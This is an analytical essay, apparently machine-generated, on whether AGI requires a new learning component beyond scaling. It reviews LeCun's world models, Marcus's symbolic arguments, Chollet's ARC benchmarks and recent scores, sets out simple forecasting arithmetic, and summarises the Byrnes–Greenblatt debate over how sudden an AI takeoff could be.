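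A trial in a real job could test whether models need a component that updates their weights from experience. Researchers could give two copies of a model the same six months of work, alongside newly hired people. Both copies would keep notes, and one would also update its weights. Suppose the copy with fixed weights stopped improving after a few weeks while the other copy and the people kept improving. If larger models with fixed weights then stopped improving at about the same point, that would be strong evidence that the component is needed. If each new generation with fixed weights kept pace with the people for longer, until one matched them over the full six months, the component would not be needed for that kind of work.

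Byrnes's experiment would test the most demanding kind of learning. Filtering out linear algebra would be difficult, because so much of science and engineering uses it. Mathematicians could instead invent a new subject with several layers of concepts, write a textbook on it, and give it to models and students. If a model with fixed weights then proved interesting results beyond the book, that would refute his prediction. A failure would support it only if larger models failed just as badly.

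Researchers could measure sample efficiency by counting how many attempts each new model needs to learn an unfamiliar skill. If the number fell steadily towards the human level as developers scaled up the same method, models would not need a new way of learning. If it stayed hundreds of times higher while the models' other abilities improved, Sutskever would probably be right that people learn in a better way.

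## World models, abstraction and symbolic rules

Three researchers have proposed what might make human learning better than that of AI models. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks people learn a model of the world by watching it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks they use explicit symbols and rules. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and long doubted that language models had much of this ability. All three have held their views long enough that we can check some of their predictions.

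### Learning to predict the world from video

A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because there are only about a hundred thousand, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. A network can predict the pixels directly, but if a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the prediction with the smallest average squared error shows a faint ball on each side, which never happens. The network also has to predict details that hardly matter, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

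LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of what is missing instead of the pixels. Each training step works roughly like this:

1. The software hides part of a video clip.
2. A network called an encoder turns the visible part into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes it.
3. A second encoder, which sees the whole clip, produces an embedding of the hidden part.
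4. A third network, the predictor, receives the first embedding and the position of the hidden part, and guesses the second embedding.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to make the guess more accurate.

The loss is the size of P(E(x), m) − Ē(y), where x is the visible part, y is the hidden part and m is the position of y. E and Ē are the two encoders, and P is the predictor. Because the encoders determine what goes into the summary, they can leave out the leaves.

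The encoders could also leave out all information about a clip. If both gave the same numbers for every clip, the predictor would always be right and the system would have learned nothing. Meta's video models avoid this by setting the second encoder's weights to a slowly moving average of the first encoder's, rather than training it directly. If the average keeps 99.9 percent of its old value at each step, it takes about 700 steps to move halfway to a new value. In late 2025 Randall Balestriero and LeCun proposed a simpler safeguard, a penalty on embeddings that don't spread out evenly in all directions.

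Meta's V-JEPA 2, published in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then froze its encoder and trained a new predictor on 62 hours of robot recordings, which included the arm's movements. The system encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal. It then uses the predictor to evaluate many possible sequences of movements, makes the first move of the most promising one, and plans again. Transformer reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2 could move objects it had never seen before.

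This is good evidence that watching video can teach a system something useful about acting. But moving an object across a table is a short task, and simulating actions still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop the approach further. World models that generate images have similar limits. AI agents can spend only a few minutes in the environments that Google's Genie 3 produces, and can do little there besides walk and jump. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2. Developers also lack the data to improve them quickly, so some pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

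LeCun's predictions about language models are easier to check. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models could correctly answer questions about such situations. His more careful claim, that scaling language models won't by itself lead to human-level AI, has not had a fair test, because developers have since added images, reasoning training and tools.

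It is also unclear how well a network can model the world from text. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board, and found that its internal activity represented the board. In a later study, a transformer learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but its implied map of the city contained nonsensical routes. Current AI systems can build better models of small worlds. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which describes how Astra worked out the mechanics of unfamiliar games and wrote them down as logical rules. These games have simple graphics and fully predictable mechanics, so the result doesn't show that Astra could do the same in a more complex setting, such as a kitchen.

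### Symbols and rules

Marcus has a simple example of what he thinks neural networks lack. Suppose we train a small network to copy four-digit binary numbers, but show it only even ones, such as 0010 and 1100. Given 1111, a person would answer 1111, but the network answers 1110. The last digit was always 0 in training, and because the network learns each output digit separately, what it learns about the first three doesn't help with the fourth. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus argued that a mind needs variables to learn a rule like "whatever x is, the answer is x".

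The induction heads that form in transformers follow a rule of this kind, since they can continue a repeated pattern whatever its tokens are. Nobody built symbols into these networks. The heads can do this because each one is applied at every position and can pass on whatever it finds there. Marcus was therefore right that the networks in his example lacked something, but a general-purpose change in architecture supplied it.

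Neural networks still don't apply rules as reliably as a calculator does. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to add, and some of them mostly failed on numbers slightly longer than those in the training data. A person who understands carrying can add longer numbers with only occasional slips.

Marcus recommended hybrids that combine neural networks with symbolic programs, and he has said that models that write and run code vindicate him. Results from ARC Prize's tests partly support him. In one test, Astra could run its own programs while playing a maze game with guards. It wrote separate programs for finding routes, the combat rules and the guards' patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. When it couldn't run code, it still invented a shorthand for its notes, such as "extend8 to3" for lengthening one of the game's mechanisms. Symbols evidently help it a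 great deal, but it learned to use them through general training, so its success is not evidence that developers must design a symbolic component.

Some start-ups are trying to build one anyway. Yuan Cao, who runs Unreasonable Labs, told the magazine Transformer that a language model is like a net that has small holes however tightly it is woven. He thinks such a model can only recombine what it has stored, and that new ideas require a graph of concepts that keeps changing after training. His company says that its system, asked for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, suggested a scaly lattice like a butterfly's wing. When two of the magazine's journalists gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them, though they say they are not experts. Scientists had also been publishing papers on such lattices for decades, so the example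 doesn't show that the symbolic part was necessary.

Marcus's complaint that neural networks invent facts has held up better. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the best score on AA-Omniscience, which tests how well models recall facts and avoid inventing them, is 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. A store of explicit facts might help, but so might training a model to output "I don't know" instead of an invented answer.

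### Chollet's definition and one of his puzzles

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task tells us little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough practice or built-in knowledge. We should measure how efficiently a system turns what it already knows, and what it experiences, into skill at something new. His formula, much simplified, is

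intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience),

where the difficulty of generalizing is high if the final test differs a lot from anything the learner has seen. Suppose two players reach the same skill at an unfamiliar game, one after 10 games and the other after 1,000. If their prior knowledge is worth 10 games each, the denominators are 20 and 1,010, so the first player is about 50 times as intelligent by this measure.

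Nobody can measure a person's prior knowledge as a number of games, so Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to require only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each puzzle consists of coloured grids of at most 30 by 30 cells (Cognizant, *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1*, 2026). The solver usually sees two to six examples of an input grid and its output, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorizing earlier answers helps little.

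In one puzzle, each input is a 3 by 3 grid and each output is 9 by 9. With # for a coloured cell and a dot for a black one, an example might look like this:

```
Input      Output

. # #      . . .   . # #   . # #
# # #      . . .   # # #   # # #
. # #      . . .   . # #   . # #

           . # #   . # #   . # #
           # # #   # # #   # # #
           . # #   . # #   . # #

           . . .   . # #   . # #
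           . . .   # # #   # # #
           . . .   . # #   . # #
```

The output is an enlarged version of the input in which a small copy of the whole input replaces each coloured cell. Most people see this after a few examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles of the original test, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97 and 98 percent. Each puzzle in its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two people with no training.

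In 2024 Chollet told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". According to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Chollet considered language models a dead end for AGI and thought they were drawing money away from better ideas.

### What raised the ARC scores

AI scores on Chollet's later tests have risen very quickly:

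| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Leading AI model | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Winner of ARC Prize's competition | 24% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best verified AI model | 92.5% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best AI model at launch | 0.50% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

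The competition entry is not directly comparable with the commercial models, because it had to run cheaply and cost only $0.20 per puzzle.

ARC Prize (2025) credits the progress up to the end of 2025 to "refinement loops" and to reasoning systems, which it considers as important an invention as language models themselves. In a refinement loop, a system proposes a solution, checks it and tries to improve it. This method suits ARC puzzles because the examples provide a built-in check: a proposed rule that gets them wrong can't be right. A system called SOAR searches for programs that solve a puzzle, then trains a language model on the record of its searches. It solved up to 52 percent of ARC-AGI-1. The early gains therefore came largely from reasoning training and search. The models that later reached 92.5 percent may also have been larger, and nobody has measured how much that contributed.

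Small models show that scale isn't necessary for a good score on ARC-AGI-1. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes training a transformer from scratch in an hour and a half. Cognizant reports 76 percent on the public puzzles for a model with 75 million parameters, which trained and answered in a little over four hours on a single processor. Its designers had built the layout of a grid into the model, and it had two attempts at each puzzle. A design that fits the puzzles can therefore replace a lot of scale, but Cognizant's method reached only about 17 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

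*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026), introduced in March, replaces the grids with 135 interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. According to The Decoder, people solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 percent. Some of those models were doing well on ARC-AGI-2, so their low scores revealed a weakness that the older test had not.

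Part of the weakness was in the software around the models. Particle News reports that a harness from Duke University raised Claude's score on one version of one game from 0.25 to 97.1 percent. ARC Prize replied that the input format was not limiting the models' performance, and kept its standard setup for official scores. According to ARC Prize (2026), the leading entry in its competition in June 2026 used a small open model that treated each game as a programming problem, writing and running Python code during play.

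Astra's two scores show more clearly what a harness can contribute, because the model is the same in both cases. With the Standard harness, it kept only the notes it chose to write between requests. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories so that it could reuse earlier work. ARC Prize tested both at six levels of reasoning effort, four of which are shown here:

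| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

This is close to the most direct test for a missing gear. At maximum effort, letting the model keep its reasoning raised its score by 36 points. This suggests that under the Standard harness the model mainly lacked memory within a task, which existing software could provide. On the games that both setups solved, the Provider Adapter runs also used 49 percent fewer tokens. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score, though scores so close to 100 percent leave little room for a difference.

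The earlier rise, from 0.50 to 62.7 percent, more likely came from the models themselves, since the Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal support. We can't tell from the scores whether the cause was a larger network, more reasoning training or practice on similar games. A sudden rise in scores also doesn't show that Astra has a new component, although ARC Prize calls the model "a noticeable step-function change".

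Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, had predicted that AI would need far more actions than people in these games, even when it succeeded, because it would have to explore more. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize acknowledges that the prediction failed and says that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

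Counting actions covers only part of Chollet's denominator because it leaves out everything Astra learned in training, which is vastly more than any player had read or practised. Vakde similarly says that ARC is still unsolved for data efficiency if we ignore language models and systems trained on large amounts of artificial data. Astra can learn a new skill from little experience, as Chollet said an intelligent system should, but it needed enormous amounts of data to gain that ability.

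Chollet was wrong about language models if Astra is still one, with further training and a harness added, because it has done what he thought such systems couldn't do. But his foundation says reasoning systems are a separate invention. If so, progress did need a new idea, and the industry he criticized found it. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations.

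### What happened to the older lists

Lists of missing abilities from before the rise of language models allow a broader check. In a November 2019 getAbstract interview, *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, Stuart Russell named four breakthroughs that human-level AI still needed: real understanding of language, managing one's own thinking, cumulative learning, and planning over long periods. He thought planning was the most important. The Go program AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work takes tens of millions of small motor decisions, which people handle by thinking at many levels, from turning the wheel to pursuing a career. His book *Human Compatible*, published the same year, lists the discovery of new kinds of action in place of planning. The two are closely related, because "drive to work" is an action that someone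 has to assemble from smaller ones.

A longer list from August 2019, AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, collected arguments from other researchers without endorsing them. Marcus is a source for all eight of its arguments about how the methods work. The table below covers both lists, and its verdicts are rough judgements:

| Missing in 2019 | List | Position in late 2026 | Main cause of progress |
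|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding language | Russell | Met for most purposes | Scale |
| Combining meanings; nested structure | AI Impacts | Met for most purposes | Scale |
| Common sense | AI Impacts | Mostly met in text, disputed for the physical world | Scale |
| Abstract rules | AI Impacts | Met for much of mathematics and coding, but not reliably | Reasoning training, tools |
| Causal models | AI Impacts | Met in small, closed worlds | Reasoning training, harness |
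| Transfer to new tasks | AI Impacts | Disputed | Scale, reasoning training |
| Managing one's own thinking | Russell | Partly met | Reasoning training |
| Long-term planning; new kinds of action | Russell | Partly met, over hours more than months | Reasoning training, harness |
| Cumulative learning | Russell | Not met, except through notes and retraining | Harness |
| Innate knowledge; needing less data | AI Impacts | Not met, but developers found or made more data | None needed so far |

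AI models have recently become better at managing their own thinking. In August 2025 the essay *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* pointed out that GPT-5 could solve doctoral-level problems but often misjudged which questions deserved careful thought. A year later, Astra kept track of unfinished plans through hundreds of moves in a game, though choosing what to think about is much easier in a game than in a job with many competing demands.

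The list from AI Impacts also has arguments that don't depend on how AI works. One was that AI still couldn't do tasks set decades ago, such as answering open-ended questions and handling objects well with a robot arm. Language models can now answer open-ended questions, but robots are still far from handling objects as well as people do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks compared AI with the detection of gravitational waves, which came 99 years after Einstein predicted them, and expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years. We can't yet say he was wrong, but progress since 2019 has been much faster than his comparison suggested.

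Models have generally gained the abilities they could learn from text or practise on tasks that software can score. They are weaker in areas that involve the physical world or experience that builds up over months. This could mean those areas need a new mechanism, but developers also have much less suitable training data for them.

### Whether past failures discredit the next claim

These lists have shrunk over time, which is a reason to distrust the next one. *AI Safety 101* (2024) reproduces another list of problems that were "nowhere near solved", taken from a history of AI published in January 2021. It included understanding a story well enough to answer questions about it and interpreting what is happening in a photograph. Models can now do both, and neither required a separate invention. If capable researchers have repeatedly mistaken a shortage of training for a missing component,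 they may be doing so again.

On the opposite reading, each advance exposes a weakness that nobody could see before. *35 Thoughts* compares AI to the computer graphics shown at an annual conference in the 1980s and 1990s. Each year the latest images looked real, but a year later, after someone had worked out how to simulate moving hair, for example, they looked like cartoons. On this view, people keep naming new gaps because they are learning what intelligence involves. The move from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 fits this view well, since models that were good at static puzzles were very poor at exploring.

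But fixing a real weakness may not require a new component. *35 Thoughts* doubted that language models could learn new ideas from a few examples in their context, because they did badly at ARC puzzles. Within a year, the best models had solved nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. The weakness that ARC-AGI-3 exposed lasted about six months. If every new gap counts as evidence of a missing component, the claim that one is missing can't be disproved before AGI arrives, because until then there will always be another gap.

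The failed claims are also weaker evidence against a missing gear than they seem. Suppose AI lacks ten abilities, and people claim that each needs a new mechanism. Ordinary progress will supply nine of them, and only the tenth needs a new mechanism. The first nine claims will fail, just as they would if no mechanism were missing. From those failures we would learn that people are bad at telling which abilities need a new mechanism, but very little about the tenth.

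So the record should lower our confidence in the people making these claims more than our confidence that something is missing. It also gives some reason to take cumulative learning more seriously than the other candidates. Russell named it in 2019, and seven years later it is still the most common answer, while models have improved at almost everything else on his list. This is limited evidence, because some item on any list has to be the last to improve.

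## What the answer changes in AI forecasts

A forecaster who doesn't know whether AGI needs a new component can still assign a probability to needing one and calculate how much the answer would change her forecast.

### The effect on dates

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AGI has an 80 percent chance of arriving within five years if scaling is enough. If AGI needs a new component, researchers have a 10 percent chance of finding it each year, and then take two more years to exploit it. They would have to find it within the first three years for AGI to arrive in time, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. If p is the probability that AGI needs the component, the forecast is

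(1 − p) × 80% + p × 27%.

This gives 69 percent if p is 0.2, 54 percent if p is 0.5 and 38 percent if p is 0.8. The discovery rate can matter just as much:

| Chance of discovery each year | AGI within five years if it needs the component | Forecast, p = 0.2 | Forecast, p = 0.5 | Forecast, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 67% | 47% | 27% |
| 10% | 27% | 69% | 54% | 38% |
| 20% | 49% | 74% | 64% | 55% |

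Someone who is fairly sure that scaling is enough can almost ignore the discovery rate. But two people who both think a component is probably missing could give forecasts of 27 and 55 percent, because one expects researchers to find it much sooner.

The forecast also depends on the delay after the discovery and the number of missing components. With a 10 percent discovery rate, the chance of AGI within five years would be 41 percent instead of 27 percent if there were no delay, and zero if the delay were five years. If AGI needed two components, and researchers looked for both at once with the same chance of finding each, the chance would fall from 27 percent to 7 percent.

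A forecaster should also change p as time passes. If she starts at 0.5 and five years go by without AGI, she should raise it to about 0.78, because that outcome was much more likely if a component was missing.

### What researchers believe

The best-known survey on scaling comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In March 2025, 76 percent of the survey's 475 respondents thought that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI, according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026).

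The 76 percent is a share of researchers, so we can't use it as p. If that 76 percent gave scaling a 20 percent chance on average and the rest gave it 70 percent, the overall average would be 32 percent, which would make p 0.68 and the five-year forecast in the illustration 44 percent. A researcher who expects one small addition next year could also give the same survey answer as one who thinks the whole field is on the wrong path. The survey is also old by the field's standards, and the best models have since nearly solved ARC-AGI-2, which was far beyond the models of that time.

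In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman, the head of OpenAI, as betting that there is another architecture to find that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on the LSTM, an older design. Marcus treats this as an admission that scaling won't reach AGI. But Altman is betting only that a much better architecture exists, and AGI might be possible without it.

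Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, says that Stanford's long-running study of AI now also finds that scaling is hitting limits. But researchers can doubt scaling and still worry about AI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes another survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

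### How long a discovery might take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) grants the sceptics' common claim that AGI needs a new paradigm, but disputes that it must therefore be far off. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years will last about T more. If we are at a random point between two paradigms, the chance that the next one arrives within t years is t/(T + t). The transformer is nine years old, so an equally important advance has a 50 percent chance of arriving within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so an advance of that size has a 25 percent chance of arriving within about five years.

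In the illustration, researchers had three years to find the component. Lindy's law implies a 25 percent chance of an advance as big as the transformer in that time, and a 16 percent chance of one as big as deep learning. These chances are close to the table's results for discovery rates of 10 and 5 percent a year. Alexander thinks the wait could be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown fast. He also expects little delay after the discovery. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and a new method could use existing data centres.

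Lindy's law is a crude tool for this purpose. It estimates when some great advance will arrive, which may not be the one AGI needs. Alexander's list of landmarks also has a gap between 1967, when the multi-layer perceptron appeared, and 2010. Someone who applied the rule in 1976 would have expected the next landmark by about 1985, though the rule would also have given about a one in five chance that it would come in 2010 or later.

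Alexander goes further and argues that a missing paradigm might hardly delay AGI. In the past, new paradigms allowed scaling to continue when an old one stopped turning extra compute into better results. If language models reach that point, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try proposals they already have. He then expects progress to resume at its earlier rate. So he would forecast by extrapolating current trends even if language models can't reach AGI.

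This is a much stronger claim than his estimate from Lindy's law. A delay of only a few months is plausible if somebody has already found the right method by the time scaling stops. Companies have many proposals for continual learning, but none has yet produced a model that keeps improving at a job for months. If the right method isn't among those proposals, the search could take years, and the old trend would be little help in predicting how many.

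The opposite objection is that if language models fail, we have no reason to expect a much better method within ten years. A commenter on Byrnes's work (discussed below) pointed out that neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its core algorithm. Another commenter replied that compute is now much cheaper. Training a system with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030, which lets many more people experiment at that scale. The second commenter still doubted that such reasons alone justified more than about a 25 percent chance of AGI within ten years, or slightly less than 3 percent a year.

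### Whether AI could find the component

The discovery rate could rise if AI systems did much of the searching. Suppose it is 10 percent in the first year, 20 percent in the second and 40 percent in the third. The chance of finding the component within three years is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 57 percent. The forecast becomes 75 percent if p is 0.2 and 61 percent if p is 0.8, a difference of 14 points instead of 31. If AI speeds up research this much, forecast dates depend far less on whether a component is missing.

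AI may already be speeding up the search for a missing component. METR tentatively attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the company's use of AI in its own research, though staff said they used it mainly as an assistant. But METR found that models were poor at designing useful evaluations, and finding an unknown component probably takes more of that kind of judgement than well-defined tasks do.

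AI has been more impressive in mathematics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians need to confirm a claim this large. Even in this account, people set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. If the proof is correct, it shows that AI can help solve a problem that defeated generations of researchers.

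But a proof is unusually easy to check. Testing whether a new training method lets a model learn a job over six months might take six months, and a method that works in a small model can fail in a large one. AI could therefore speed up the search most if the component shows clear benefits in short, small experiments. This is plausible, since induction heads were visible in very small transformers. If the component only becomes useful at large scale, the time and compute needed for experiments would limit the search, however many AI researchers took part.

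AI agents may also be worse at research because they lack the component. An agent that can't build up experience over months would have trouble pursuing a difficult idea for that long. But people can help it keep track of the project, and other agents can read its notes.

### Why a late discovery could matter more

If insight and compute are complements, as Ngo suspects in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an insight adds more when researchers find it late. How much more depends on what the component does. Suppose compute grows fourfold every year, so that it takes five years to go from 1,000 units to a million. We can then measure a component by how much growth in compute would have brought the same benefit:

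| Effect of the component | Value if found at 1,000 units | Value if found at a million units |
|---|---|---|
| Saves 1,000 units of compute | 6 months | 6 hours |
| Makes each unit do the work of 16 | 2 years | 2 years |
| Makes C units do the work of C^1.2 | 1 year | 2 years |

In the first row, the component substitutes for compute and soon hardly matters. In the second, it complements compute, and a late discovery adds far more in absolute terms but puts developers no further ahead of the trend than an early one. Waiting makes the discontinuity larger only in the third row, because there the component's advantage grows with scale.

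A missing gear could be of the third kind. Suppose current models benefit little from six months of experience, and a new way of learning would let larger models benefit much more than smaller ones. Discovering it in 2030 could then bring a larger jump than discovering it in 2026. Nobody has shown this for any proposed component. New architectures have changed how performance depends on compute, as Byrnes notes in comparing LSTMs with transformers, but the gap between an old architecture and a new one doesn't have to grow with compute.

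AI Impacts also argues that if more hardware alone brought unusually large gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it by the time AI reached any given level. A sudden gain from hardware would require the opportunity to benefit from more of it to appear suddenly, for example because someone discovered a new algorithm.

### Byrnes and Greenblatt on a sudden takeoff

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes how abrupt the discovery might be. Byrnes believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and that people will eventually find. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as one learning algorithm repeated in about 100 million similar units. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. This core is closer to a secret sauce than to a missing gear, because Byrnes expects the new algorithm to replace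 language models, not complete them.

Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to need very little compute. He guesses that a single gaming processor could train a system with human-level ability, using a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. Once such a system did anything impressive that existing AI couldn't, he thinks it would take at most about 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, an AI much better than people at almost everything. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same step. Byrnes thinks takeoff could be very sudden even if the AI never improved itself. He thinks AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away, but has little confidence in that estimate.

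If he is right, trends in language models would give almost no warning. Governments that monitor the largest data centres would also miss most of the danger, because tens of thousands of people and organizations could train such a system.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied that a worse version of the new method would come first. Developers would probably combine it with language models, so its benefits would add to the existing trend. They would run it on enormous clusters long before it was efficient enough for a gaming processor. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming processor, someone will use a large cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research.

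Greenblatt added that a method with a simple core can still take years to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet researchers needed many years to make them as good as they are.

He also used the game of Go to estimate how long AI might spend near the human level. He measured ability in standard deviations of human players' skill. A strong player might be two standard deviations above the median, and a program far beyond any person might be seven and a half above it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human games, gained perhaps two to four standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, so he estimated that it needed 30 to 300 times more compute to cross this gap. For AI at the level of the best people, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, which means the same gap would take nearly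 40,000 times more compute.

Whether such an increase takes days or years depends on how much hardware the new method uses when it first works. If it works on one processor, a company with 100,000 processors could supply all the extra compute almost at once. If it first works on the company's largest cluster, even a 300-fold increase would take about four years if compute grew fourfold each year. Greenblatt's argument therefore requires the weak early version to be useful enough for someone to run it at great scale.

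Byrnes doubts it, because he thinks many parts of the brain's algorithm are essential, so a system that lacked some of them would do nothing that existing AI couldn't already do. He also expects little benefit from combining the new method with imitation, which gives language models much of their ability. In his view, Alice would learn less by automatically repeating whatever she heard Bob say than by first considering whether it made sense.

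Another commenter objected that if the brain's algorithm consists of 20 innovations, each must have been useful when it evolved, so a system with only some of them should already be somewhat intelligent. Adding the rest might take a lot more work. A third commenter compared this to a steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone who takes a modern one apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

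The steam engine shows that Byrnes's scenario is possible, but AI researchers mostly work differently. They usually start with a system that works and keep a change if it helps, so they are more likely to notice a partial version of a new method. This makes Greenblatt's account seem more likely, though he and Byrnes disagree about when the new method becomes useful, and that is hard to settle before anyone has it.

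### How often technologies jump

A common objection to Byrnes is that if a much more powerful method existed, someone would have found it already. Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, which was still unproven when he wrote despite a million-dollar prize, as a reminder that a problem can go unsolved through a long search and still have an elegant solution.

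*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a more systematic search for leaps, covering 38 technological trends. The team at AI Impacts found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, measured at the earlier rate, and another 53 that produced smaller or less certain discontinuities. Large, clear ones occurred about once in a thousand years per trend, which would give a particular trend roughly a 0.5 percent chance of one in the next five years. The team chose many of the trends because people suspected they contained jumps, so the typical rate may be lower.

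This rate is a good reason to doubt any confident prediction of a jump, but it applies poorly to AI. When a field is already moving fast, a jump must be enormous to equal many years of progress at the previous pace. Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. Ten years at that pace is 30 doublings, or about a billionfold increase. A component that multiplied an AI's time horizon by eight overnight could transform many jobs, but it would count as only one year of progress.

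The researchers' historical examples can also be read in more than one way. Nuclear weapons are among the clearest discontinuities. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half to twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Grace suggests several possible reasons: fission released a new kind of energy, the chain reaction had a threshold, governments spent an enormous amount, and by the time scientists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort. AI already receives huge investment, but nobody has identified an equivalent of fission.

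Yudkowsky and Christiano interpreted the Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer differently. Yudkowsky pointed out that the brothers' earlier prototypes were not slower versions of a working aeroplane. Christiano answered that the Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, and that by then many people would be working on aircraft. Grace's figures support both of them. The Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles per hour, so even if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. Aircraft improved for 16 years before one could cross without stopping. When one did, in 1919, the record crossing speed jumped, because the aircraft flew about four times as fast as the best passenger ship.

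The jump in 1919 came from crossing a payoff threshold, years after the new component first worked. An AI that learned on the job might follow a similar course. Its first version could perform worse than an AI that relied on good notes. It could then improve for several years without attracting much attention, and replace many workers soon after it became reliable enough to employ.

AlphaGo beat the European Go champion 5–0 in 2015, which its developers said was about a decade earlier than experts had expected. But in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only one year off. AlphaGo looks much less sudden given that programs took more than 30 years to go from human beginner to superhuman level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

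AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi, might have been a discontinuity in how many games one system could play well. AI Impacts had not investigated this, and questioned whether anyone had been trying hard to improve on that measure. A jump is less surprising in something that few people were working on. Grace's team did examine two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and found no substantial discontinuity in either.

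A jump may also change the rate of progress that follows it. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. In high-temperature superconductors, for example, the first surprising material led quickly to several better ones. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a forecaster who saw a new component produce a jump should expect faster progress afterwards, not a return to the old rate.
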